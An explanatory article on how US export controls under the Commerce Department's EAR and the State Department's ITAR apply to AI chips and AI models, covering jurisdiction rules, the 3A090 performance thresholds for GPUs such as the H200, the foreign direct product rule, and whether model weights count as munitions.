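# US export controls on AI chips and AI models: the Commerce Department's EAR and the State Department's ITAR

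## Two statutes, two agencies and two lists

The United States controls exports through two main systems. The Commerce Department runs one for civilian goods and for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The State Department runs the other for weapons and military services. Commercial AI chips fall under the Commerce system, and the State Department's list of military items does not name any general-purpose AI model. There is still dispute over how far either system covers hosted models, which customers use over the internet while the model stays on the provider's servers. In June 2026 Commerce used its export powers to restrict access to two hosted models made by Anthropic. Legion, a legal technology firm with staff in Canada, went to court over the order, as the law firm HSF Kramer recounts.

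### What counts as an export

An export control requires people to get the government's permission, usually a license, before sending certain things or knowledge to a foreign country or a foreign person. The Constitution forbids Congress to tax exports, so the government has relied on bans and quantity limits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021). Many controlled exports are not shipments in the ordinary sense, so the definitions matter.

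Congress defined the terms of the Commerce system in the U.S. Code's *§ 4801. Definitions*. An item is a commodity, software or technology, so a processor and the program that tests it are both items. Technology includes information, written down or not, that is necessary to develop, produce or use an item. The sequence of temperatures and gases a factory uses to etch a processor would be technology.

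If a company in California ships a rack of processors to a buyer in Japan, that is an export, a shipment or transmission out of the United States in any manner. If the buyer sends the rack on to Malaysia, that is a reexport, a shipment from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian owner then sells the rack to another firm in Malaysia, or switches it from weather forecasting to weapons design, that is an in-country transfer, a change of end user or end use within the same foreign country. US law claims authority over all three steps, even though the last two need not involve any American.

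A fourth kind of export, the deemed export, is the release of technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Under the Commerce rules in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, a release can be a conversation or a look at equipment that reveals how it works. An engineer in Texas who explains a controlled manufacturing process to a colleague from India on a work visa has made a deemed export to India. Foreign persons do not include permanent residents or certain protected people such as refugees. Sharing object code, the machine-readable form of a program, with a foreign person in the United States is not a deemed export, but sending it abroad is an export.

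The two systems assign the foreign person to a country differently. Commerce looks only at the most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Boston College's *Key Definitions*, written for the university's researchers, explains that the State Department counts every citizenship the person has ever held, plus any permanent residency. So if an engineer gave up Chinese citizenship and became a Canadian, a release to her is an export to Canada under the Commerce rules and to both Canada and China under the State Department's. In 2019, Commerce reviewed 1,320 deemed export licenses, about 4 percent of all the applications it received. The Congressional Research Service reports that about 44 percent of those deemed export licenses were for Chinese nationals.

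Under Part 734, sending or storing unclassified technology or software abroad is not an export if end-to-end encryption of a set standard protects it and nobody deliberately stores it in a country under a US arms embargo. But anyone who shares the password knowing that this will release the contents needs the same authorization that the contents would require.

Under the State Department's rules, a defense article is an item on the department's list, and technical data is know-how about such an item. *§ 120.33 Technical data* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, covers information required for, among other things, the design, production, operation, repair or modification of a defense article, such as the blueprint of a missile's guidance unit. Software directly related to a defense article is also technical data, whereas the Commerce rules treat software as a separate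 kind of item. Both systems exclude information that is already public, and the State Department also excludes general principles of science and engineering commonly taught in schools and universities.

The eCFR's *§ 120.32 Defense service* defines a defense service to include helping foreign persons design, manufacture, repair or use defense articles, supplying them with technical data, and giving foreign forces military training. An American mechanic who teaches a foreign army's crews to fix a tank's targeting system provides a defense service, whether the lesson takes place in the United States or abroad.

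The Commerce statute has no equally broad category for services. Besides items, it covers US persons' activities involving a short list of subjects: nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, plants that make chemical weapons precursors, foreign maritime nuclear projects, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. This helps explain why the Commerce rules are hard to apply to hosted models. A customer who types a question and reads the reply has clearly received a service from the provider, but it is much less clear whether any item has moved.

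### From statute to list

Each system runs from an act of Congress, through a set of regulations and the office that administers them, to a list of items.

| | State Department | Commerce Department |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Arms Export Control Act of 1976 (AECA) | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) |
| Regulations | International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), 22 CFR 120–130 | Export Administration Regulations (EAR), 15 CFR 730–774 |
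| Office | Directorate of Defense Trade Controls (DDTC) | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) |
| List | US Munitions List | Commerce Control List |
| Word for know-how | Technical data | Technology |

The Munitions List sets the scope of military export controls. Section 38 of the AECA, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, authorizes the President to decide which items are defense articles and defense services, and the designated items make up the list. Exporting any of them requires a license unless the statute or the regulations make an exception.

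Each entry on the Commerce Control List has a code, called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), a description and the reasons for control. But the EAR extend well beyond these entries to cover everything in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is now, and some foreign-made goods that contain American content or rely on American technology. Most of these items need no license most of the time. An item that is "subject to the EAR" is under BIS's authority, but it needs a license only if a further rule about the item, its destination, its user or its use requires one. Items under the State Department's exclusive control through the ITAR are outside the EAR, and separate rules determine which list an item belongs on.

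The two statutes have different aims. Congress passed the AECA in 1968 as the Foreign Military Sales Act and gave it its present name in 1976. Its controls are meant to further "world peace and the security and foreign policy of the United States". Officials deciding on a license must consider whether the export would contribute to an arms race, help someone develop weapons of mass destruction, support terrorism, make conflict more likely or damage arms control agreements. The policy statement at the head of the act in the U.S. Code also endorses sales to friendly countries for the common defense, but calls for restraint by the President.

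ECRA's policy statement in the U.S. Code gives much more weight to the competitiveness of American firms than the AECA's does. Congress allowed export controls only after full consideration of their effect on the American economy, and "only to the extent necessary" for national security or foreign policy. The security aims include keeping items out of weapons programs and terrorism, preserving US military superiority and protecting human rights. Congress also required the government to keep evaluating how the controls affect American technological leadership, and stated that controls by one country alone generally work less well when foreign suppliers sell the same thing. A chipmaker can therefore cite ECRA when it argues that a new rule will give its market to foreign rivals.

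The same section ends by allowing the President to use the authority only in furtherance of "all of the objectives" in its ten preceding paragraphs. It seems more natural to read this as an instruction to weigh the ten objectives together than as a literal requirement that each control advance all of them. The literal requirement would be very hard to meet, since a control that protects military superiority may well reduce commercial leadership.

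### How the Commerce rules outlived their first statute

ECRA is much younger than the regulations it now authorizes. Congress first gave the President modern export control powers in 1940, for military equipment, and in 1949 passed what one account calls the first comprehensive peacetime system. The present EAR descend from the Export Administration Act of 1979. These laws had expiration dates, and from the 1970s Congress repeatedly let them lapse. When that happened in 1976, President Gerald Ford kept the controls in force under the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. Later presidents used the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate foreign commerce after declaring a national emergency.

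Emergency powers, originally a stopgap, kept the EAR in force from 1994 to 2018, except during a ten-month revival of the 1979 act that ended in August 2001. The Congressional Research Service puts the total at nearly 24 years. ECRA repealed the 1979 act in August 2018 and has no expiration date, so Commerce no longer needs a declared emergency to regulate chip exports. ECRA also defined the EAR to include the regulations already in force under IEEPA, so exporters did not have to learn a new set of rules.

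In 2009 the Obama administration began a review intended to create one licensing agency and one control list. The Congressional Research Service judges that the review arguably achieved neither, but the administration did move many less sensitive military parts from the Munitions List to the Commerce list. Between 2010 and 2018, DDTC's yearly caseload fell by 56 percent, while the number of licenses BIS processed rose by 55 percent. The combined total dropped from 104,133 to 71,294, in part because a new exception in the Commerce rules allowed some exports to low-risk countries without a license.

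### Country Group D:5 and the arms embargoes

Although the two systems have separate lists, the EAR rely on the State Department to determine which countries belong to one of their country groups. That group, Country Group D:5, consists of countries under a US arms embargo. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740—Country Groups*, it is drawn from section 126.1 of the ITAR and from State Department notices, and the State Department's list controls if the two departments' lists differ. Section 126.1 sets out a policy of denying licenses for defense articles and services to the countries it names, with exceptions for some of them. In the text that FindLaw publishes, China, Iran and North Korea are among the countries with no country-specific exception.

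In Cambodia's case, the White House announced the end of the arms embargo on October 26, 2025. The U.S. Department of State published an amendment to section 126.1 on November 7, citing Cambodia's "diligent pursuit of peace and security" and its renewed defense cooperation with the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) removed Cambodia from D:5 in February 2026, calling this a conforming change. For the three months in between, Commerce's table was out of date and the State Department's list prevailed.

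This matters for AI because Commerce has built much of its chip policy on D:5. Companies with headquarters in a D:5 country or Macau already needed a license for advanced chips wherever they operated. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the idea to foreign data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies. (The rule has "Super Intelligence", or "SI", where earlier ones had "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the official term.)

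Weapons embargoes are a rough guide to where AI chips might do harm. They cover Haiti and the Central African Republic, which are unlikely to train advanced models, and omit countries through which chips might be diverted to China. BIS addressed the omission in its November rule, which adds a license requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal.

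### Who else has a say in a Commerce license

The State Department also takes part directly in Commerce's decisions, as do the Departments of Defense and Energy. ECRA requires the Secretary of Commerce to consult all three (U.S. Code). An order that predates ECRA, Executive Order 12981, gives each of them authority to review any license application submitted to Commerce (Federal Register, 1995). President Clinton signed it in 1995. ECRA also includes a nonbinding "sense of Congress" that licensing should remain consistent with that order (U.S. Code).

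The Congressional Research Service described the licensing procedure in 2021. Commerce has nine days from registering an application to decide it, return it, ask for more information or refer it to the other departments. A department that receives a referral has 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and must give a legal basis for recommending denial. If it doesn't respond in time, it is treated as having no objection. If the departments disagree, the case goes to an Operating Committee. The Secretary of Commerce selects the committee's chair, who hears the recommendations and decides the case alone.

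A department that disagrees with the result has five days to appeal, through one of its presidential appointees, to a committee of assistant secretaries. If a department dissents from the committee's decision, its head can appeal to a board of the four Secretaries. Both bodies decide by majority vote. Commerce chairs both but has only one of the four votes, so the other three departments can overrule it if they agree and escalate the case. These steps must finish within 90 days of registration, excluding pauses the rules allow. The final appeal is to the President, who has no deadline.

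## How an item is assigned to one list or the other

These Commerce procedures don't apply to items on the Munitions List, so an exporter has to know which list covers an item before applying for a license. Exporters usually determine this themselves by comparing the item with the two lists in a fixed order. If they are unsure, they can ask the State Department for a ruling.

### The order of review

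An exporter checks the Munitions List first. Under Commerce's instructions, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 4 to Part 774*, an exporter who finds the item there can stop, because the item is a defense article and the Commerce list does not apply. Items that are neither under the ITAR nor under another agency's exclusive control fall under the EAR by default, as the State Department noted in the Federal Register (2025).

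eCFR's *The United States Munitions List* has 21 categories, including missiles (Category IV), military electronics (XI) and fire control, laser and imaging equipment (XII). The exporter picks a category based on the item's general characteristics, then tries to match its features and functions to a specific entry. Some entries name or describe an item, such as bomb sights. Others are catch-alls, which cover unnamed parts if they are "specially designed" for something on the list. If an item fits both kinds of entry, the entry that names or describes it prevails, according to the order of review in Lexaris' copy of the ITAR's opening part, *22 CFR Part 120*.

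If nothing on the Munitions List fits, the exporter turns to the Commerce Control List and works through it as follows:

1. Choose one of ten categories, numbered 0 to 9, and one of five product groups, lettered A to E. In the code 3A090, for example, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components.
2. Look for an entry in the "600 series" or the "9x515" series that names the item. The 9x515 entries cover spacecraft and some radiation-hardened circuits that used to be on the Munitions List.
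3. If there is none, check the catch-all entries in those two series for specially designed parts.
4. If those don't fit either, check the remaining entries in the product group.
5. If no entry describes the item, classify it as EAR99, the label for everything under the EAR that has no code of its own.

An EAR99 item usually needs no license unless the destination, user or use is prohibited.

The Munitions List does not contain every military item. Some fall under the 600 series of the Commerce list, and Commerce licenses their export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Complete list of Key terms used in the “Specially Designed” Decision Tool* describes the 600 series codes as the munitions entries within the Commerce list. They cover items that were once on the Munitions List, or that appear on the military list of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries that coordinate their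 export controls.

A defense article also stays on the Munitions List when an exporter builds it into an unlisted product, unless the ITAR specifically provide otherwise. If a company puts even one ITAR-controlled chip into a drone for inspecting crops, it needs the State Department's approval to send the drone abroad with that chip inside.

### What "specially designed" catches and releases

Much of the sorting depends on the term "specially designed." The definition in eCFR's *Specially designed* first covers a very wide set of items and then excludes some of them.

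It covers an item that meets either of two tests. Under the first, the item has properties, as a result of development, that are "peculiarly responsible" for achieving the performance or function that the Munitions List entry describes. The regulation's example is a vehicle that carries combat swimmers and is designed to dock with a submarine. Under the second, the item is a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software for use in or with a defense article. Taken alone, the second test would cover an ordinary bolt in a tank and the commercial operating system on a warship's computers.

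The releases deal with the bolt and the operating system. They are open to parts, components, accessories, attachments and software, but not to complete weapons or systems. Any one of them is enough:

- The government has already ruled, in a formal jurisdiction decision, that the item is under the EAR.
- The item is a fastener, washer, spacer, wire, solder or similar basic hardware.
- It has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as an item used in a product that is in production and not on the Munitions List.
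- Its developers knew that it was for use both with items on the Munitions List and with products that are not on it.
- Its developers made it as a general-purpose item, without knowing of a use in any particular product or type of product.

To use the releases based on what developers knew, an exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as concept designs, marketing plans, patent declarations or contracts. "Knowledge" also includes awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer if someone deliberately avoided learning the facts. A startup that always meant to sell its sensor to carmakers as well as the army, but never wrote this down, might be unable to prove it years later.

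The releases also don't apply to entries that don't use the words "specially designed". Category XII, for example, lists "fire control systems", the equipment that aims and fires weapons, without those words. A product that fits that description is covered even if its manufacturer sells it to civilian customers.

### How the State Department adds an item

The State Department can designate an item as a defense article if the item meets the criteria of an existing entry on the list or has performance capabilities equivalent to those of a listed article. A new kind of item qualifies if it provides "a critical military or intelligence advantage" that warrants control under the ITAR. The Defense Department must concur in designations.

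Rewriting a category of the list takes time, so the State Department can put an unlisted article in Category XXI until it amends the category where the article belongs. The Director of DDTC's Office of Defense Trade Controls Policy makes this decision. The Director also decides whether to control the article's unnamed parts, whether to label it significant military equipment, and whether to exclude it from some licensing exemptions.

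The department judges whether an advantage is critical by considering the article's function and performance, and the controls that other countries impose on such items. The listed factors do not include the foreign sales that American firms would lose. American competitiveness is a repeated concern in ECRA, so an AI company would have a weaker basis under the ITAR for opposing a listing on commercial grounds.

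Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security has its own holding place for unlisted items, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*. This table covers items that provide "at least a significant military or intelligence advantage", or that warrant control for foreign policy reasons. Commerce can use it only if the Defense and State Departments agree. Neither agency's rule defines how much more the State Department's term "critical" requires than "significant". But because of the Commerce table, a new technology with obvious military value does not have to go to the State Department. If the departments agree, Commerce can control it under a looser standard within days or weeks of noticing it.

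On paper, removing an item from the Munitions List is harder than adding one. The State Department must notify Congress at least 30 days before it removes any item, under eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction*, which has no matching requirement for additions.

### Asking for a ruling

A company that can't tell whether the Munitions List covers its product can ask for a commodity jurisdiction determination. It can also use the procedure to argue that a listed product should move to Commerce. The procedure, set out in eCFR's *Commodity jurisdiction determination requests*, begins when the applicant sends DDTC an electronic form, the DS-4076. Manufacturers and exporters of defense articles normally have to register with DDTC, but an applicant can request a determination without registering first.

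The evidence covers the article's form, fit, function and performance, along with other information from the applicant, including specifications, brochures and a history of the product's design, development and use. For software, "form" means design, logic flow and algorithms, "fit" means the ability to connect with a defense article, and "performance" means how effectively the program does its designated job. A developer asking about an AI model would need to explain what the model was built to do, how well it does it, and whether it connects to any weapon.

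DDTC consults the Defense and Commerce Departments and, where appropriate, other agencies and industry. It must tell Defense and Commerce when a case opens and closes, and the three departments settle any disagreement under established procedures. DDTC has ten working days to give a preliminary response but no fixed deadline for its final determination. If it has not issued one after 45 days, the applicant may ask for faster treatment.

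An applicant who loses can ask the Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Defense Trade Controls to reconsider, and should get a written answer within 30 days. The applicant can then appeal to the Assistant Secretary for Political-Military Affairs. Both are State Department officials, so the department that wants to keep an item on its list also hears the appeals.

A commodity jurisdiction ruling identifies the proper licensing agency but does not give permission to export, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commodity Jurisdiction* page. A change to the Munitions List or a later determination can supersede a ruling in favor of Commerce. Commerce has a separate service that tells people an item's code on its own list or whether they need a license, but the Bureau directs them to the State Department for a formal decision on whether the item is under the ITAR. A company with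 only a Commerce classification may therefore still not know which agency has jurisdiction.

### A data center GPU

A GPU is a processor, originally for graphics, that developers now use in large numbers to train and run AI models. The first category to check is Category XI, whose component entries include chips programmed for defense articles, circuit boards with layouts specially designed for defense articles, and certain radar modules. A GPU sold to cloud companies fits none of these.

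Suppose a defense contractor buys the same GPU and mounts it in a military radar. The GPU now meets the broader of the two catches because it is a component for use in a defense article. But it is identical to the GPUs in civilian servers, so it qualifies for release even if a catch-all entry would otherwise apply. The radar needs a State Department license, which can also cover a spare GPU in the same shipment, but the spare would remain under Commerce's jurisdiction afterward.

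Data center GPUs are not 600 series items on the Commerce list, and the most advanced ones fall under 3A090. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that chip factories and packaging firms must presume that certain advanced logic chips belong in paragraph 3A090.a. The November 2026 rule gave them fewer ways to rebut this presumption when the chip's designer is not approved or authorized. The presumption affects only where a chip falls within the Commerce list, and there is no comparable dispute over whether commercial GPUs belong on the Munitions List.

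Defense Department funding could put a prototype under the ITAR. Category XI covers developmental electronic equipment that the department funds under contracts dated July 1, 2015, or later. It makes exceptions for equipment already in production, equipment that a jurisdiction ruling has placed under the EAR, and equipment that the contract describes as intended for both civil and military applications. A chip company that takes military research money therefore has good reason to get that description into the contract before signing.

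### A chip for a missile seeker

A seeker is the part of a missile that finds and follows the target. Category IV lists seeker systems specially designed for missiles. Suppose an engineer designs a chip whose only job is to pick out an aircraft's engines from a seeker's infrared images. The chip is an application-specific integrated circuit, meaning it is built for one function. Category XI lists such circuits if they are "programmed for defense articles", so this chip is clearly under the ITAR. A civilian buyer would not release it, because the entry does not use the words "specially designed" and the number of customers doesn't affect whether a chip counts as application-specific.

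Programming alone can change which list a chip falls under. A programmable logic device is a chip that the buyer configures after purchase. This entry in Category XI does not cover a blank one, but the device becomes a defense article once an engineer loads the seeker's logic onto it. If the engineer instead programs it for a 600 series item, Commerce controls it under the code 3A611.

A case would be borderline if an engineer loaded the device with a general method for sharpening infrared images, which a missile company and a maker of medical scanners both buy. The device is arguably programmed for image processing rather than for a defense article. A commodity jurisdiction request would be a sensible precaution, especially if the missile company had written the specification.

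### The weights of a general-purpose language model

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. The Munitions List names no general-purpose model, so the exporter has to check whether any broader entry covers the weights.

The ITAR's definition of software includes, but is not limited to, algorithms and application programs. It seems reasonable to treat a model's weights as software, or as part of it, though the definition was written before this question arose and does not mention them. Even so, the relevant software entries are narrow. One in Category XI covers software specially designed for intelligence purposes that collects or analyzes information from the electromagnetic spectrum, such as intercepted radio signals. A model built to write code, answer questions and draft letters does not meet that description. An army's use of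 the model alongside a weapon does not make it "specially designed" either, provided the developer can show that it was a general-purpose product. A company that advertised its model to the public from the start should have plenty of documents that show this.

A more ambitious argument would treat the weights as technical data, on the grounds that a model trained on much of the internet has absorbed know-how about weapons. Tests by the Law Reform Institute, described in Just Security, give that premise some support. Working with an expert who had previously analyzed commodity jurisdiction cases for DDTC, the institute tested models from four leading American developers on several categories of weapons. Every model produced information that would likely count as technical data. But the tests covered only outputs. To treat the weights as technical data, one must also accept that a file of numbers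 is itself information "required for" designing a missile because someone can get such information out of it. The file also produces text unrelated to weapons, such as recipes and tax advice, and I know of no entry that would put it on the list because of what it might be asked to write.

So under the present list these weights are not a munition, and they fall under Commerce's jurisdiction by default. Their status under the EAR is much less settled. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models relied on a rule about military intelligence. According to Mayer Brown (2026), that rule lets BIS require a license for any item subject to the EAR if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military-intelligence users or uses in countries such as China and Russia. The rule applies regardless of the item's classification code, so it would cover EAR99 items too. The firm called it novel to treat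 an AI model as an item under the EAR and to treat access to a model as an export.

### The same model, fine-tuned for targeting

Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. Suppose a contractor fine-tunes the model on an army's strike records and weapon specifications, and the resulting software selects targets and aims a gun. The Munitions List includes fire control systems by name, and software "directly related" to a defense article is technical data. On almost any reading, this version falls under the ITAR, and its licensing and registration requirements apply.

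Now suppose the model only reads intelligence reports and gives a staff officer a ranked list of possible targets, without controlling any weapon. The nearest entries cover command and intelligence systems, but they have conditions. One requires the system to be specially designed to integrate or employ certain other defense articles. It is debatable whether a program that produces a list for a human reader does this, and the answer might depend on how closely it connects to the systems that fire the weapons. If its inputs include intercepted signals, the entry for intelligence software is also a serious candidate.

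I doubt that the contractor could win release for the fine-tuned version by arguing that the underlying model was a general-purpose product. The ITAR define development to include "modification of an existing design", so the relevant records seem to be those of the fine-tuning project. If they describe one military customer and one military use, they count against release. The contractor would have a better case if it had been building a tool for both army staff and, say, disaster relief agencies, and had the records to prove it.

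The data used to develop an item can also determine which list it falls on. Category XVII covers any article that the government has classified for national security and is not listed elsewhere. Category XI also covers any electronic part, equipment or system being developed using classified information. A contractor that trains a targeting system on secret strike records may therefore be subject to the ITAR even if the system's function alone would not have settled the question. The answer is less clear for unclassified data. JD Supra's *ITAR & AI-Enabled Defense Technologies* treats the status of training data, algorithms and weights as the difficult part of the inquiry.

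None of this moves the original model onto the Munitions List, because the contractor has made a new item from it. Similarly, an army that bolts a gun to a pickup truck does not change the status of unmodified trucks.

### Whether military use makes a model a munition

Armed forces already use frontier AI, and some people would say that this sorting overlooks that. *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (Opinio Juris, 2026) describes Anthropic's model Claude as deeply embedded in classified American systems, where it supports analysis, operational planning and intelligence work. It also reports an allegation that US forces used Claude in the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* (Miller and Swift, 2026) describes a court brief in which Anthropic said that it has no access to the model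 once the Defense Department deploys it. When Commerce restricted Anthropic's models in June, a post by Mike Masnick among Techdirt's *export controls* stories described the government as treating AI "like weapons".

Under a note in the ITAR, an article's intended use after export, whether military or civilian, is not by itself a factor in whether the ITAR apply. Laptops, boots and spreadsheets do not become defense articles when an army buys them, and a missile seeker remains a defense article even if a museum buys it.

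The history of a product's use is part of the evidence in a commodity jurisdiction case, and a component designed for use with a weapon can meet the "specially designed" test. But military use alone does not put a product on the U.S. Munitions List; an entry on the list must also cover it.

The June order is evidence against the munitions theory because Commerce issued it, as Khawam recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Commerce would have had no authority over the two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, if they had already been munitions.

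A better argument for treating frontier models as munitions would rest on their capabilities. If a model could reliably break into an adversary's military networks, for example, the State Department might conclude that it provides a critical military or intelligence advantage and place it in Category XXI, even before any army had used it. The department would also have to consider how other countries control such models and get the Defense Department's agreement. Until it makes that decision, a general-purpose model remains under Commerce's jurisdiction, even if many armies use it.

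## How the Commerce rules control an AI chip

The Nvidia H200, a data center GPU, shows how the Commerce rules apply to a single product. Nvidia designs the chip in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes it, and Chinese internet companies want it to train and run AI models. The chip's specifications determine its code on the Commerce Control List. Whether a shipment needs a license then depends on where the chip is going, who owns the buyer, who will use the chip, and for what purpose.

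### Total processing performance and performance density

The entry for advanced chips, 3A090, relies on two measures. The first is total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third, and these operations make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. The formula includes a 2 because data sheets usually count a multiply-accumulate as two operations. A reader using a data sheet's figure can therefore skip the doubling and multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip handles.

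The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Nvidia also advertises twice the speed for "sparse" calculations, which skip some of the zeros, but the rules count only dense ones. If a chip works at several bit lengths, the rules use the highest result. The H200 gets the same result at 8 and 16 bits, because it is half as fast at 16 bits. The older H100 has the same processor with less memory, so its TPP is the same.

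The second measure is performance density:

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that carries the circuits. The rules measure its area in square millimeters and count only silicon with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind that chipmakers use in more advanced processes, from about 16 nanometers down. The H200's die measures 814 square millimeters, which gives a performance density of about 19.4.

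A chip falls under 3A090 if it meets any of these tests:

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H200's TPP is more than three times the highest threshold, so it belongs in 3A090.a whatever its density.

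Density matters for smaller chips. If Nvidia cut the H200's design into quarters and sold four small chips for customers to wire together, each would have a TPP of 3,958, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4, so it would still fall under 3A090.a. To get a chip of that speed out of 3A090 altogether, Nvidia would have to spread the circuits over about 2,470 square millimeters of advanced silicon, nearly three times the largest die that a standard lithography machine can print in one exposure. Adding cheap silicon made with older technology to the package would not help, because its area doesn't count.

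Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if their makers neither designed nor marketed them for data centers. The exemption covers most gaming graphics cards, but not Nvidia's RTX 4090, which has a TPP of roughly 5,285.

Nvidia's H20 shows that a company can design a chip to fall just under these thresholds. Its TPP is about 2,368 and its density about 2.9, compared with the table's 2,400 and 3.2. But it kept very fast memory, which is valuable for running large models and which neither measure counts. In April 2025 the government stopped H20 sales to China anyway, using an is-informed letter. In such a letter, BIS tells one company that it now needs a license for particular items, users or uses. Three months later the administration told Nvidia that it could resume shipments, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. So an exporter can't rely on the published thresholds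 alone.

### From the chip to the server

Most buyers want a server rather than a loose chip. The code 4A090 covers computers, electronic assemblies and components that contain a chip meeting the limits of 3A090. A server with one H200 is a 4A090 item, as is a server with eight. A machine with a hundred chips that fall below the limits is not, even if together they can do more arithmetic than an H200, because the limits apply to each chip separately.

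Servers also tend to contain encryption, which has its own codes on the Commerce list. An exporter could once have argued that an AI server belonged under one of those codes and was therefore not subject to the chip controls. In October 2023 BIS closed this gap by adding paragraphs ending in ".z" to nine other entries, including 5A002.z and 5A992.z for encryption products. A server in a .z paragraph is subject to the same AI chip controls as one under 4A090.

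### Four ways to need a license

Any one of four facts can create a license requirement for an H200.

Whether a chip needs a license depends partly on its destination. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule restored license requirements for three of Commerce's country groups and added five more countries. Group D:1 covers countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 covers those that raise missile technology concerns, and D:5 covers arms-embargoed countries. China, which includes Hong Kong for export control purposes, is in D:5.

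An order can also require a license because the buyer's ultimate parent company has its headquarters in China, even if the buyer is elsewhere. Neither location nor ownership triggers a license requirement when a Munich carmaker orders H200s for its own factory, but ownership does when the Munich office of a Beijing company places the same order. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this rule applies wherever the subsidiary is. The article suggested that Chinese firms might have bought newer Nvidia chips without licenses during an 18-month gap in enforcement. Trump administration officials disputed that the gap had existed.

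The doubt probably arose because the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had rewritten the license requirements, and the government then declined to enforce it but did not restore the older text. Morrison Foerster says it was unclear in this period which parts of the rule remained valid. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated the headquarters requirement as an existing one.

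A chip can also need a license because of who will use it. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people that can't receive some or all items under the EAR without a license. A listed firm can't avoid the requirement by taking delivery in a friendly country. Separate rules cover military and military-intelligence users in certain countries.

Finally, some end uses, including nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons, require a license even if the buyer looks harmless. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) extended the requirement to items intended for a supercomputer in China. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit ones, within 41,600 cubic feet. The November 2026 control on data centers that rent out computing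 power is also an end-use control.

The last two triggers often depend on "knowledge," which, as under the ITAR, includes awareness that something is highly probable. A distributor who sells 500 servers to a new company with no website and a rented mailbox can't safely rely on the defense that nobody mentioned China.

### A chip made in Taiwan

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan and could ship it to Malaysia without the chip entering the United States. US law covers this shipment through the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, in section 734.9(h) of the EAR. The rule makes a foreign-made item subject to the EAR if two things are true.

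First, the item must be a covered type, such as a chip under 3A090 or a server under 4A090. Second, it must have a close enough connection to American technology. An item meets this second test if it is the direct product of certain technology or software that is itself subject to the EAR, such as controlled chip-design software. It also meets the test if the factory that made it, or a major component of that factory, is the direct product of certain US-origin technology or software. A major component is equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

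The factory test gives the rules their wide reach. TSMC's production lines use etching, deposition and inspection machines from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. If one essential machine on the line meets the test, so does the chip. A processor designed by a Taiwanese engineer for a Taiwanese company, with no American parts, would still be subject to the EAR if it met the 3A090 thresholds and was made on such a line.

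An H200 shipped from Taiwan to a Japanese-owned data center in Japan needs no license if neither the user nor the use is restricted. Since November 2026, the same chip shipped from Taiwan to Malaysia has needed a license unless the buyer qualifies for the exclusion for American companies. Shipping it directly from Taiwan to Shanghai also requires a license, which Commerce will probably refuse.

The rule once applied only to chips going to particular countries or to companies headquartered in them. The AI Diffusion Rule extended it to chips going anywhere. The November rule repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule but kept this worldwide scope, which Morrison Foerster calls a major development. The chip sent to Japan is therefore under BIS's authority from the moment it leaves Taiwan, and remains so if the Japanese owner later resells it to a company in China.

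### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The first version of the chip controls, in October 2022, used a different test. It covered a chip only if the chip had a processing score of 4,800 or more, calculated much like today's TPP, and could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on two of its chips and sold them in China as the A800 and H800. They could do arithmetic as fast as the originals, but the entry did not cover them.

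In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped connection speed as a criterion and added performance density. The rule ended the trade in A800 and H800 chips. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, it kept the strict requirements for China, exempted chips for consumer applications and created a license exception for certain chips that required exporters to notify the government first. It also introduced the worldwide license requirement based on where a buyer is headquartered, and extended the destination-based requirements beyond the arms-embargoed countries to others, including Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

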